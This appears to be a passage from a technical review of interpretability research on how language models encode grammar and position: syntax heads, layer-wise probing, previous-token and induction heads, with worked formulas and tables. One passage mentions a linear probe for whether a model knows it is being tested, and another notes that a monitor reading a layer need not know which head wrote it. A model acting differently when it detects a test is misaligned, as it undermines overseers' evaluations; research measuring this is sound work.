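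$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $L_{\text{BERT}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D(i)$ is the set of words whose parent is word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight that any head places between words $i$ and $j$. When $\lambda$ was positive throughout training, syntax heads did not form and the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while, which Chen and colleagues attribute to competition between syntax heads and other useful strategies.

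The penalty discourages every head from linking related words, so it blocks a whole channel of information along with the specialised heads. Across ordinary training runs that differed only in their random starting point, models with stronger syntax heads were not better at grammar. Still, the penalty experiment gives stronger causal evidence than anyone has for a decoder. GPT-2's developers never released copies from the middle of training, so Timkey and Linzen could not check whether its subject heads remain from an earlier stage. They propose using the Pythia models for that test.

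Other researchers have looked for heads by their effect on the output, regardless of their attention maps. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes activation patching in three multilingual decoders. In each, patching a single layer seemed to switch the grammatical structure of the output: layer 14 in Llama 3 8B, layer 15 in Aya Expanse and layer 11 in mGPT. The effect appeared to come from a single component within that layer in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, but was more spread out in mGPT. The heads involved also shifted the output slightly towards the language of the text the activations were copied from, so they were not purely grammatical.

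*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) zeroed one component at a time and found that several heads contributed to each grammatical transformation and that none was a bottleneck. This appears to conflict with the patching result, but the two are compatible because a head that can steer the output when patched may still be dispensable. The same ablations attributed 65% of the total effect to the feed-forward parts and 35% to attention. If that ratio holds more widely, even a complete list of a decoder's syntax heads would leave out most of its grammatical processing.

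## Where grammatical information sits across layers

Attention heads and feed-forward parts both write to the residual stream, so a probe trained on a layer's output can pick up grammatical information from either source. The best-known result from this method is in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which found that BERT's lowest layers were enough for labelling parts of speech and that parsing needed somewhat higher ones. Recognising named entities, assigning semantic roles (who did what to whom) and resolving coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing) needed higher layers still, in that order. Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in roughly the same order, in a chain that engineers called a pipeline.

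### How a probe produces an order

In edge probing, a probe receives BERT's vectors for one or two spans of a sentence and predicts a label, while BERT's weights stay fixed. For example, given the vectors for "the dog" and "chased", the probe should label the dog as the one doing the chasing.

To locate a task, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. Let $S_l$ be the score of the probe that can use all layers up to $l$. The gain from layer $l$ is $\Delta_l = S_l - S_{l-1}$, and the "expected layer" is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

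$$\bar{l}=\frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

Here are invented scores for a model with four layers:

| Layers the probe can use | Part of speech, % | Coreference, % |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors only | 60 | 50 |
| Up to layer 1 | 80 | 52 |
| Up to layer 2 | 90 | 60 |
| Up to layer 3 | 94 | 75 |
| Up to layer 4 | 96 | 80 |

For parts of speech, the gains are 20, 10, 4 and 2, which gives an expected layer of 60/36, or about 1.7. For coreference, the gains are 2, 8, 15 and 5, which gives an expected layer of 83/30, or about 2.8.

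This number shows where the score improves, but other layers may also contain the information. Once a probe labels 96% of words correctly, later layers can add very little to the score, even if they all contain the same information.

The order is also an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can differ. The probes usually identify an entity's type before its semantic role, but in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits" they did the reverse. By layer 2 or 3 they had settled on "toronto" as the target of the action, while its entity label changed from a place to an organisation (here, a sports team) only between layers 3 and 7.

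### What the order depends on

*Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) reproduced the order without training a probe, by looking at how BERT fills in a hidden word at each layer. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, although the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model. Researchers disagree about why the tasks come out in this order.

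In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) also confirmed the original measurements, but proposed that the distance between the words a task connects explains much of the pattern. A named entity is usually a few words long, while two expressions that refer to the same person can be far apart. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, tasks with long spans will seem to depend on later layers, whatever kind of linguistic knowledge they require.

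They tested this by comparing parsing with entity recognition on examples of similar length. In every length range, parsing had the lower expected layer. But when they took only parsing examples that spanned at least 9 tokens and only entities that spanned 3 to 5, parsing had the higher one. Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox. It is easy to produce with invented numbers:

| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall average |
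|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 3 | 6 | 80% | 5.4 |
| Entities | 4 | 7 | 20% | 4.6 |

Parsing comes a layer earlier in both columns and still comes later overall, because most of its examples are long.

Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths, so the ranking that people cite as a fact about BERT depends heavily on that mix. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings and more than 96% of them cannot be obtained with any mix.

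Factors other than length also matter. Aoyama and Schneider found that the layer where syntactic or semantic information appears differs between word classes. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) built a probe that also takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds. They found stronger regularities than those across layers and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain BERT.

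The probe might also learn the task by itself. A classifier with enough parameters can memorise that "dog" is a noun without using any grammatical information from BERT. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they give each word a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "walked" always a 2. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is poor evidence that the model represents grammar.

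### Probing newer models

Researchers mostly stopped probing for grammar before they turned to decoders. In their review, Graichen and colleagues counted 24 probing studies of encoders in 2022 and 9 in 2023, and found hardly any studies of decoders that relied on probing alone.

The largest exception is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. An October 2025 version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covered eight linguistic tasks and found that the old order persists. In BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, parts of speech and parsing came first, followed by entities and semantic roles in the middle layers and coreference later. This is the best evidence that the order carries over from encoders to decoders, but the objection about length applies here too, unless the examples for the different tasks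 span similar distances.

The version that Li and Subramani published in July 2026 focuses more narrowly on two properties of single words, lemma and inflection. The lemma is the dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share. Inflection includes features such as the past tense, which "walked" and "jumped" share. In this version, they trained a separate probe on each layer, so the results show where the information is available, not only where it first improves a score.

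Linear probes identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy declined towards the last layer. Small neural networks did better than linear probes in the later layers, so some of the information was still there in a form that linear probes cannot decode. For inflection in English, accuracy stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in every layer of every model, and neural networks did no better than linear probes.

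These two patterns held across architectures, sizes and training methods, including in instruction-tuned models. The size of the decline in lemma accuracy varied, but the variation did not follow the split between encoders and decoders. Accuracy fell most in DeBERTa, an encoder, from 0.9 to 0.3, while Pythia 6.9B, a decoder, kept relatively high accuracy throughout.

It is less clear how much these results show about grammar. The lemma probes had low selectivity and seem to have relied largely on memorising words, which is easiest in the first layers, where a token's vector is still close to its input. The inflection probes had high selectivity, so they learned more than a list of words, but English inflection is often visible in the word itself, as with the "-ed" in "walked". A model can pass that information from layer to layer without parsing anything, so inflection is an easier test than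 coreference or a long-distance grammatical link.

If a property is equally readable in all layers, it makes little sense to ask which layer it belongs to. Tenney and colleagues' measure would still assign it an expected layer, probably a low one, because later layers would not improve the score.

### Models with more than 8 billion parameters

The evidence for larger models is thinner. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained probes on short texts such as "A church and organ" in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. The results gave some support for a progression from simple to more abstract content across layers. But the late layers also stored information from earlier in the text without making it more abstract, and the larger model did not follow a steady progression.

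*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V3, a decoder far larger than any that Li and Subramani probed. It averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical structure and subtracted this average from the vector of another such sentence. This made the sentence's vector much less similar to those of its grammatical matches. Subtracting an average over sentences with the same meaning also reduced similarity to sentences with that meaning. DeepSeek-V3 therefore encodes both grammatical structure and meaning at least partly in a linear form.

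Exact positions are harder to carry over. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compared five encoders with five decoders of 14 to 32 billion parameters and found that where word-meaning features appear to sit depends strongly on the method used to locate them. Position can also change with model size, at least for one property unrelated to grammar. According to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, a linear probe for whether a model is in a test works best in the late layers of small Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models and in the early layers of larger ones. Copying this probe's position from a small model to a large one would therefore misplace it, even within one model family.

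### Switching off the units that respond to grammar

None of these probes shows that a model uses the information. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven open decoders use it by ablating units, which are single numbers in the residual stream after each layer. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 units, 1,600 for each of its 48 layers.

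They used the BLiMP sentence pairs, which cover 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 pairs each. For each phenomenon, they recorded every unit's activation at the last token of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then selected the 1% of units (768 in GPT-2 XL) whose activation size differed most reliably between the two. Selections made on two separate halves of the pairs overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

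They then selected units on one half of the pairs, set them to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The average hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Parameters, billions | Loss of accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 3.92 |
| Falcon3 3B | 3.2 | 5.28 |
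| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 5.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.3 | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 6.9 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 12.72 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points. In DeepSeek's model, the loss is smaller than the average loss from random units. All seven models are decoders of fairly similar size, and the same procedure found consistent units in them, yet the share of grammatical performance that depends on these units differs by a factor of more than 25. Testing only Gemma would have led to a much stronger conclusion than testing only DeepSeek's model. The loss may be so small in DeepSeek's model because it spreads the same information over more units, which a method that selects the top 1% would miss.

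Kryvosheieva and colleagues also asked whether different phenomena depend on the same units. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general-purpose grammar module. The main overlap was among types of agreement, such as those between "dogs" and "bark", "these" and "dogs", or "girls" and "themselves". On average, one type of agreement shared 15% to 23% of its units with the other types, but only 6% to 8% with unrelated phenomena.

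They take this as evidence that agreement is a real category inside the models, but one of their controls weakens the case. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar intact. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped 13% with the agreement units, more than the units for other grammatical phenomena did. Part of what the types of agreement share may therefore be a response to an unexpected word.

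### The weight of English and BERT

Most of this evidence comes from English. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 69% of the studies tested only English and 91% included it. Findings can change with the language. When Li and Subramani probed for lemmas in Turkish, which expresses a lot of grammar through suffixes, accuracy fell from 0.95 in the early layers to 0.25 in the late ones. In Russian it fell only to between 0.6 and 0.8. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that Gemma's agreement units for Russian overlapped with its English ones by about 10%, and those for Chinese by about 2%.

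The focus on BERT also leaves a gap in the comparison by size. Encoders tended to score higher than decoders on BLiMP for a given size or amount of training data. But above a billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, Graichen and colleagues found results only for decoders, so these studies don't show whether the encoders' advantage would persist in larger models.

### From a layer to a head

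Suppose a linear probe for grammatical subjects does much better on layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B than on layer 9. Layer 10 has 32 attention heads and a feed-forward part, and any of them could have added the information. Alternatively, the information may already have been in layer 9 in a form the probe could not decode, and layer 10 may only have rearranged it.

Finding grammatical information in a layer's output also does not show that the layer's attention heads put it there. Even if a head attends from verbs to their subjects, an earlier layer may have already written the information that identifies the subject. So although BERT's layer order persists in newer decoders, its syntax heads may not. Even the ablations by Kryvosheieva and colleagues do not settle this, because each unit in the residual stream sums the output of many components.

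This doesn't matter for a monitor that reads a property from a whole layer, since the information only has to be in the layer, whichever head put it there.

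## Attention heads that track position

A positional head attends to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token, whatever the words are. These heads complicated the search for syntax heads, because adjacent words are often grammatically related. They are among the early findings most likely to hold in frontier decoder models, since any language model has to keep track of word order.

### Neighbour heads in translation models and BERT

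Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French using an encoder and a decoder. The encoder had 6 layers of 8 heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the previous or next token. The largest weight averaged above 0.8 in every positional head. To a large extent, these were also the heads that contributed most to the output, according to a method that traces each prediction back through the network.

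To find out how many heads the model needed, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\bigl(1-P(g_i=0)\bigr)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. When Voita and colleagues pruned only the encoder, 10 of its 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU points of the full English–Russian model. BLEU scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. For film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. Pruning removed positional and syntactic heads last. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for all the functions they had identified.

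Because the model kept training while it lost heads, the remaining heads could take over functions from the removed ones. In heavily pruned encoders, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows that attention to neighbours is useful for translation, but not that the intact model depended on any particular head.

They also pruned all three kinds of attention in the model together:

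| Encoder heads left | Decoder heads left | Decoder-to-encoder heads left | BLEU if trained from scratch at this size | BLEU after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 48 | n/a | 29.6 |
| 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.47 | 29.62 |
| 12 | 21 | 25 | 28.95 | 29.36 |
| 8 | 13 | 15 | 28.56 | 29.06 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.41 | 28.90 |

The decoder heads in the second column work under a causal mask, which makes them the closest here to the heads of a GPT-style model, and more of them survived at every stage. The claim people often cite this paper for, that most attention heads are dispensable, was truer of its encoder than of its decoder. Voita and colleagues sorted only the encoder's heads by function.

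Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT-base that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one.

### How a head finds the previous token

In BERT's first layer, the vector for the token at position $i$ is essentially the sum of a word vector $x_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score for position $i$ attending to position $j$ is

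$$(x_i+p_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(x_j+p_j)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and only $p_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,p_j$ depends on the positions alone. If that term is large whenever $j=i-1$ and outweighs the other three, the head attends to the previous token whatever the words are.

Suppose four positions have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The key matrix leaves them unchanged, while the query matrix shifts the 1 one place to the left and multiplies it by 5. The query at position 3 is then (0, 5, 0, 0), which scores 5 against the key at position 2 and 0 against the others. After the softmax, position 2 gets 148.4/151.4, or 98%, of the weight. BERT's 512 position vectors are much less tidy, and nothing in the design relates one position to the next, so the model has to learn from data which position comes before which.

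Rotary encoding builds the relation in. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that the rotation comes after the multiplication by the query and key matrices, whereas older encodings come before it. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and turns the arrow by a fixed angle per position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write the score as

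$$q_i^\top R^{\,j-i}k_j=\sum_{m=1}^{d/2}\bigl(q_i^{(m)}\bigr)^\top\rho(g_m)^{\,j-i}\,k_j^{(m)},\qquad g_m=\theta^{-2(m-1)/d}$$

where $\rho(g_m)$ is a rotation by $g_m$ radians and $\theta$ is 10,000 by default. The first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian.

Their recipe for a previous-token head gives every token the same key and uses that key, turned back by one step, as every token's query. At position 8, the encoding turns the query forward by eight steps. Since the query started one step behind, it ends up where the key at position 7 does. How well any other key matches depends on the cosine of the angle between it and the query. Here is an invented head with two pairs, which turn by 1 and 0.5 radians per token, at the end of an eight-token text. The score is ten times the sum of the cosines.

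| Token attended to | Fast pair | Slower pair | Sum | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 | 0.003 |
| 1 back | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.994 |
| 2 back | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 | 0.003 |
| 3 back | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.000 |
| 7 back | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.03 | 0.000 |

The head relies mainly on the fast pair to separate neighbouring tokens. But seven tokens back, the fast pair has turned almost full circle and nearly matches again, so the slower pair is needed to rule that token out. This head would still fail in a longer text, because both pairs nearly match again 14 tokens back. Real heads have many more pairs to prevent this. The slowest pairs contribute almost nothing because they barely turn from one token to the next.

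### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Google's Gemma 7B has 128 such pairs in each head. Barbero and colleagues measured the length of the query and key arrows for each pair, which limits how much that pair can affect the score. In most layers the slow pairs had by far the longest arrows. The model used the fast pairs mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast pairs, and both were positional. In head 5 each token attends to itself, and in head 8 it attends to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

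Some heads respond to both position and content. Another Gemma head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. It uses fast-rotating pairs to check the position and, apparently, slow-rotating ones to attend to the start by default. Purely positional heads are probably a minority in most decoders. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scored all 512 heads of Llama 3.2 1B for how much they respond to position and to content, and found that content predominated.

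It's less clear that a model needs the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with different position encodings and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. On Wikipedia text, the model with ordinary rotary encoding scored 4.463, and one with no position encoding scored 4.859. A model without rotation in the fastest quarter of its pairs scored 4.459, slightly better than the ordinary one, but it did slightly worse on a second dataset (6.468 against 6.443). Its fastest remaining pair turned by only about 0.1 radians per token, so a head would need much longer query and key vectors in that pair to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Either the model learned such vectors or it managed with less precise positional heads, and perplexity alone can't show which.

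### What the causal mask takes away and adds

A decoder can't have next-token heads, which rules out five of the nine neighbour heads in BERT-base. The mask leaves previous-token heads untouched.

The causal mask gives a decoder some information about position even without positional encoding. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens, the first token gets half of the weight at position 2, a tenth at position 10 and a thousandth at position 1,000, so a later layer could estimate the position from the first token's share in the head's output. In an encoder, that share would be the same at every position.

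But this signal is a poor basis for a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without position encoding cannot produce the pattern in general. Their counterexample uses repeated tokens, which have identical keys, so the head cannot favor the nearest one. Information from lower layers could help, but it fades as the sequence gets longer. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, point out that the evenly weighted averages at positions 1,000 and 990 share 99% of their terms.

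### When previous-token heads form

Trott used previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, to test how far a finding carries over between closely related models. The test covered Pythia decoders with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size there were nine training runs with different random seeds, and Trott examined 16 saved copies from each run on ten English stories of about 1,000 words. The score of a head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens is its average attention from each token to the one before:

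$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{A_h(2,1)+A_h(3,2)+\dots+A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

For example, $A_h(3,2)$ is the attention from the third token to the second. A score of 0.6 means that on average 60% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. For each saved copy, Trott tracked the highest score of any head.

In all four sizes, this score rose sharply at around training step 1,000, when the models had processed about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.95). The average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. However, an $R^2$ this high is easier to reach than it sounds, because most of the variance comes from the jump itself. One curve would fit any group of models well if they jumped at about the same time.

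The remaining differences followed model size, with the heads appearing earlier, strengthening faster and reaching higher scores in larger models. Some of this may only be because larger models have more heads to search, with 384 in Pythia 410M and 24 in Pythia 14M.

The location of the heads was much less consistent. In Pythia 14M, the strongest head was usually in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, Trott found some sign of a peak in the middle layers and lower average scores towards the end of the network, but little else in common.

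Trott measured only attention and notes that the heads' function remains untested. The models also come from one family trained on the same data, and the largest has about one six-thousandth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. So the experiment is good evidence that training reliably produces previous-token heads in small decoders, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of frontier models.

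### Previous-token heads at 7 to 70 billion parameters

The pattern also exists in larger decoders, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Yang, Cho and colleagues (*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, 2025) tested how much such heads matter in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model eight worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, followed by a new case. They ranked all heads by their attention to the previous token and set the output of the top 10% to zero, which in Llama 2 70B means 512 heads. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the top groups.

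| Model | Intact, % correct | Without the top previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.57 | 33.11 | 79.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.09 | 26.89 | 77.89 |

These very large effects are the best evidence that attention to the previous token still matters at this size. The control was less clean in the smaller Llama 2 7B, because removing random heads alone cut accuracy from 75.13% to 48.15%.

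It is harder to say what the heads are needed for. With them removed, both 70B models scored below the roughly 39% that random guessing would average across the six tasks. The models had probably stopped producing valid labels in many cases, which looks more like general damage than the loss of one skill. Yang and colleagues also found that removing these heads made the internal representations of different classes harder to separate when the prompt contained no examples. Previous-token heads are concentrated in early layers, where damage affects all later layers, while random heads can come from any layer. Random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer control.

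A narrower intervention had a much smaller effect. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024), Cho, Kato and colleagues studied heads that copy information into a label from the token just before it, for example from the colon in "Sentiment: positive" to "positive". They found many such heads in Llama 3 70B and Falcon 40B. In Llama 3 8B, they kept all the heads but cut the attention links from the example labels to the preceding token. Cutting these links in the first quarter of the layers lowered accuracy by 2.24 points from 68.55%, and cutting them in more layers lowered it by about 3.4 points. Cutting the same number of unimportant links lowered it by at most 0.18 points.

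The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues removed whole heads at every position in the text, while Cho and colleagues cut only a handful of links. Together, the results suggest that large decoders rely on previous-token heads throughout a text, and that copying into the example labels is a small part of what these heads do.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced a more specific role for previous-token heads. They gave Gemma 2 9B sums whose answers were one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so that the expected answer to "3+3=" was 7. By patching activations, they found previous-token heads that attend from each wrong answer to the equals sign and seem to register the mismatch between the answer the model expected and the one given. Other heads then carry the "+1" to the new sum. When the researchers replaced the output of six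 of these other heads with their output on correct sums, leaving the previous-token heads in place, the model went back to ordinary addition every time. The circuit resembles an induction circuit, which also begins with a previous-token head. They found the same groups of heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Ye and colleagues identified the previous-token heads in this circuit by their attention at certain positions in arithmetic prompts, so these heads may not be positional by the standard of Voita and colleagues. They are also in late layers, whereas Barbero and colleagues found their example in the first layer. We therefore shouldn't expect a large model to have a single previous-token head at a particular depth.

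A faster way to search very large models might be to use their weights alone. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, defines a measure of how strongly rotary encoding can affect a head:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}\frac{\lVert G(\Delta)-G(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert^2}$$

Here $G(\Delta)$ is the matrix that turns two token vectors into a score when they are $\Delta$ tokens apart, and $\mathcal D$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8, … up to the model's maximum length. If $\rho$ is 0, distance within this set has no effect on the head's scores. In four models with up to 7 billion parameters, induction heads had low $\rho$, as expected of heads that match content. Bento did not measure previous-token heads, which should have high $\rho$. Heads that could use position but don't might also have high $\rho$,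 so the method would give a list of candidates to check.

### Sliding windows and layers without position encoding

Sliding windows don't prevent previous-token heads from working, but a lack of position encoding could. Some hybrid models omit position encoding from the layers that can access the whole text. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Kimi K3 among these models.

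Such layers can still pick up relative position from the layers between them. Dawes and colleagues explain this for sliding windows. If a layer averages over the last 64 tokens, its outputs at neighbouring positions have 63 tokens in common and its outputs two positions apart have 62, so nearby tokens end up with similar vectors. In the simplest case, with a window of $w$ tokens, two outputs $d$ positions apart have a similarity of $1-d/w$ until it reaches zero, regardless of the text's length. A later layer can learn to prefer keys that resemble its query and so favour recent tokens. In models with 120 and 350 million parameters, this preference grew stronger during training. It also appeared when Dawes and colleagues replaced the sliding windows with the type of linear attention used in *Kimi K3*.

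However, this similarity falls gradually with distance, and a previous-token head must concentrate its attention on one position. With a window of 128, the formula gives a similarity of 0.992 for the previous token and 0.984 for the one before it. A head would have to magnify that difference enormously to single out the previous token.

The model may not need sharp positional heads in those layers if other layers have them. In hybrids with up to about a billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that heads with a positional bias concentrated on few tokens, while heads without position encoding gathered information from across the text. A ratio of three rotary heads to one unencoded head worked best in most of their comparisons. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) removed position encoding from the full-attention layers of models with 0.22 and 0.66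 billion parameters, whose other layers had 128-token windows. Results improved on long texts and stayed about the same on short tasks. If previous-token heads are as important as the ablations in Llama suggest, the windowed layers in these models presumably contained them.

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B still has rotary encoding in its 23 softmax layers, so previous-token heads could form there as they do in Gemma. In Kimi K3, previous-token heads would need position information from the linear layers. Those layers might also carry information from the previous token themselves, which would leave no attention map to inspect. The experiments on hybrids all used small models trained for the purpose, so it is not known which of these happens at full size.

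## Induction heads: the circuit and whether large models have it

Previous-token heads form the first half of the best-known circuit in language models. The second half is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Together, they let a model continue a passage it has already seen once.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

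Suppose a model has to continue the text "red fox blue owl red". If the sequence is repeating, the next token is "fox". A head at the last "red" needs to attend to the earlier "fox", but the two tokens have nothing in common. The head could easily find the first "red" because it matches, but that position has no information about "fox", since the causal mask stops it from attending to later tokens.

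The previous-token head solves this problem in an earlier layer. At every position, it adds information about the preceding token to the residual stream, so the vector at "fox" now includes "preceded by red". The induction head's query at the last "red" matches that label. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the weights are as follows:

| Token | Label from the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
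|---|---|---|---|
| red | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| fox | preceded by "red" | 5 | 0.974 |
| blue | preceded by "fox" | 0 | 0.007 |
| owl | preceded by "blue" | 0 | 0.007 |
| red | preceded by "owl" | 0 | 0.007 |

The induction head then raises the probability of the token it attends to, so the model predicts "fox".

Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the part of the attention score that does the matching is

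$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,\bigl(W'_O W'_V\bigr)\,x_{j-1}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the current token, $x_{j-1}$ is the vector of the token before position $j$, and $W'_V$ and $W'_O$ are the value and output matrices of the previous-token head. In an induction circuit, this product is large whenever $x_i$ and $x_{j-1}$ represent the same token, whatever that token is. The circuit therefore also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

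*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second induction circuit in GPT-2. In this circuit, the earlier head attends from the last "red" to the first one and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This works because GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream. Models with rotary encoding don't, so they presumably rely on the first circuit. Two models can therefore pass the same test for induction heads even if their heads are connected differently. Trott's relational axis is meant to capture this kind of difference.

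### The induction score

To find induction heads, researchers feed a model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. Familiar phrases can't help the model here, so it can only predict the second half by looking back at the first. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) calculates the score of a head $h$ as an average:

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{A_h(N+1,\,2)+A_h(N+2,\,3)+\dots+A_h(2N-1,\,N)}{N-1}$$

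Here $N$ is the number of tokens before the copy begins (1,000 in that study), and $A_h(N+1,\,2)$ is the head's attention from position $N+1$ to position 2. With $N=4$, the second copy starts at position 5, and the head should attend from there to position 2. A score of 0.9 means that the head puts an average of 90% of its attention on the correct position.

This score covers only half of the definition that Olsson and colleagues use. They require prefix matching, which is the attention pattern, and also copying, which means that the head's output raises the probability of the attended token. The two can come apart, as these three heads from their model with 13 billion parameters show:

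| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Matches words across English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The second head attends to the right places but does little to raise the attended token's probability directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. The third head also worked on lists such as "June grape: 1, blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type.

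### What the original study showed

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 decoder models and saved copies of each during training. The small models had one to six layers, and some had no feed-forward blocks. The largest model had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which was 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. In the same period, the token-loss difference (how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th) rose from under 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error, to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

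The changes in individual predictions fit the copying explanation. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name reappeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

One-layer models never formed induction heads, as expected if the circuit needs one layer to label the tokens and another to match them. To test this explanation, Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each key could include some of the previous token's key:

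$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

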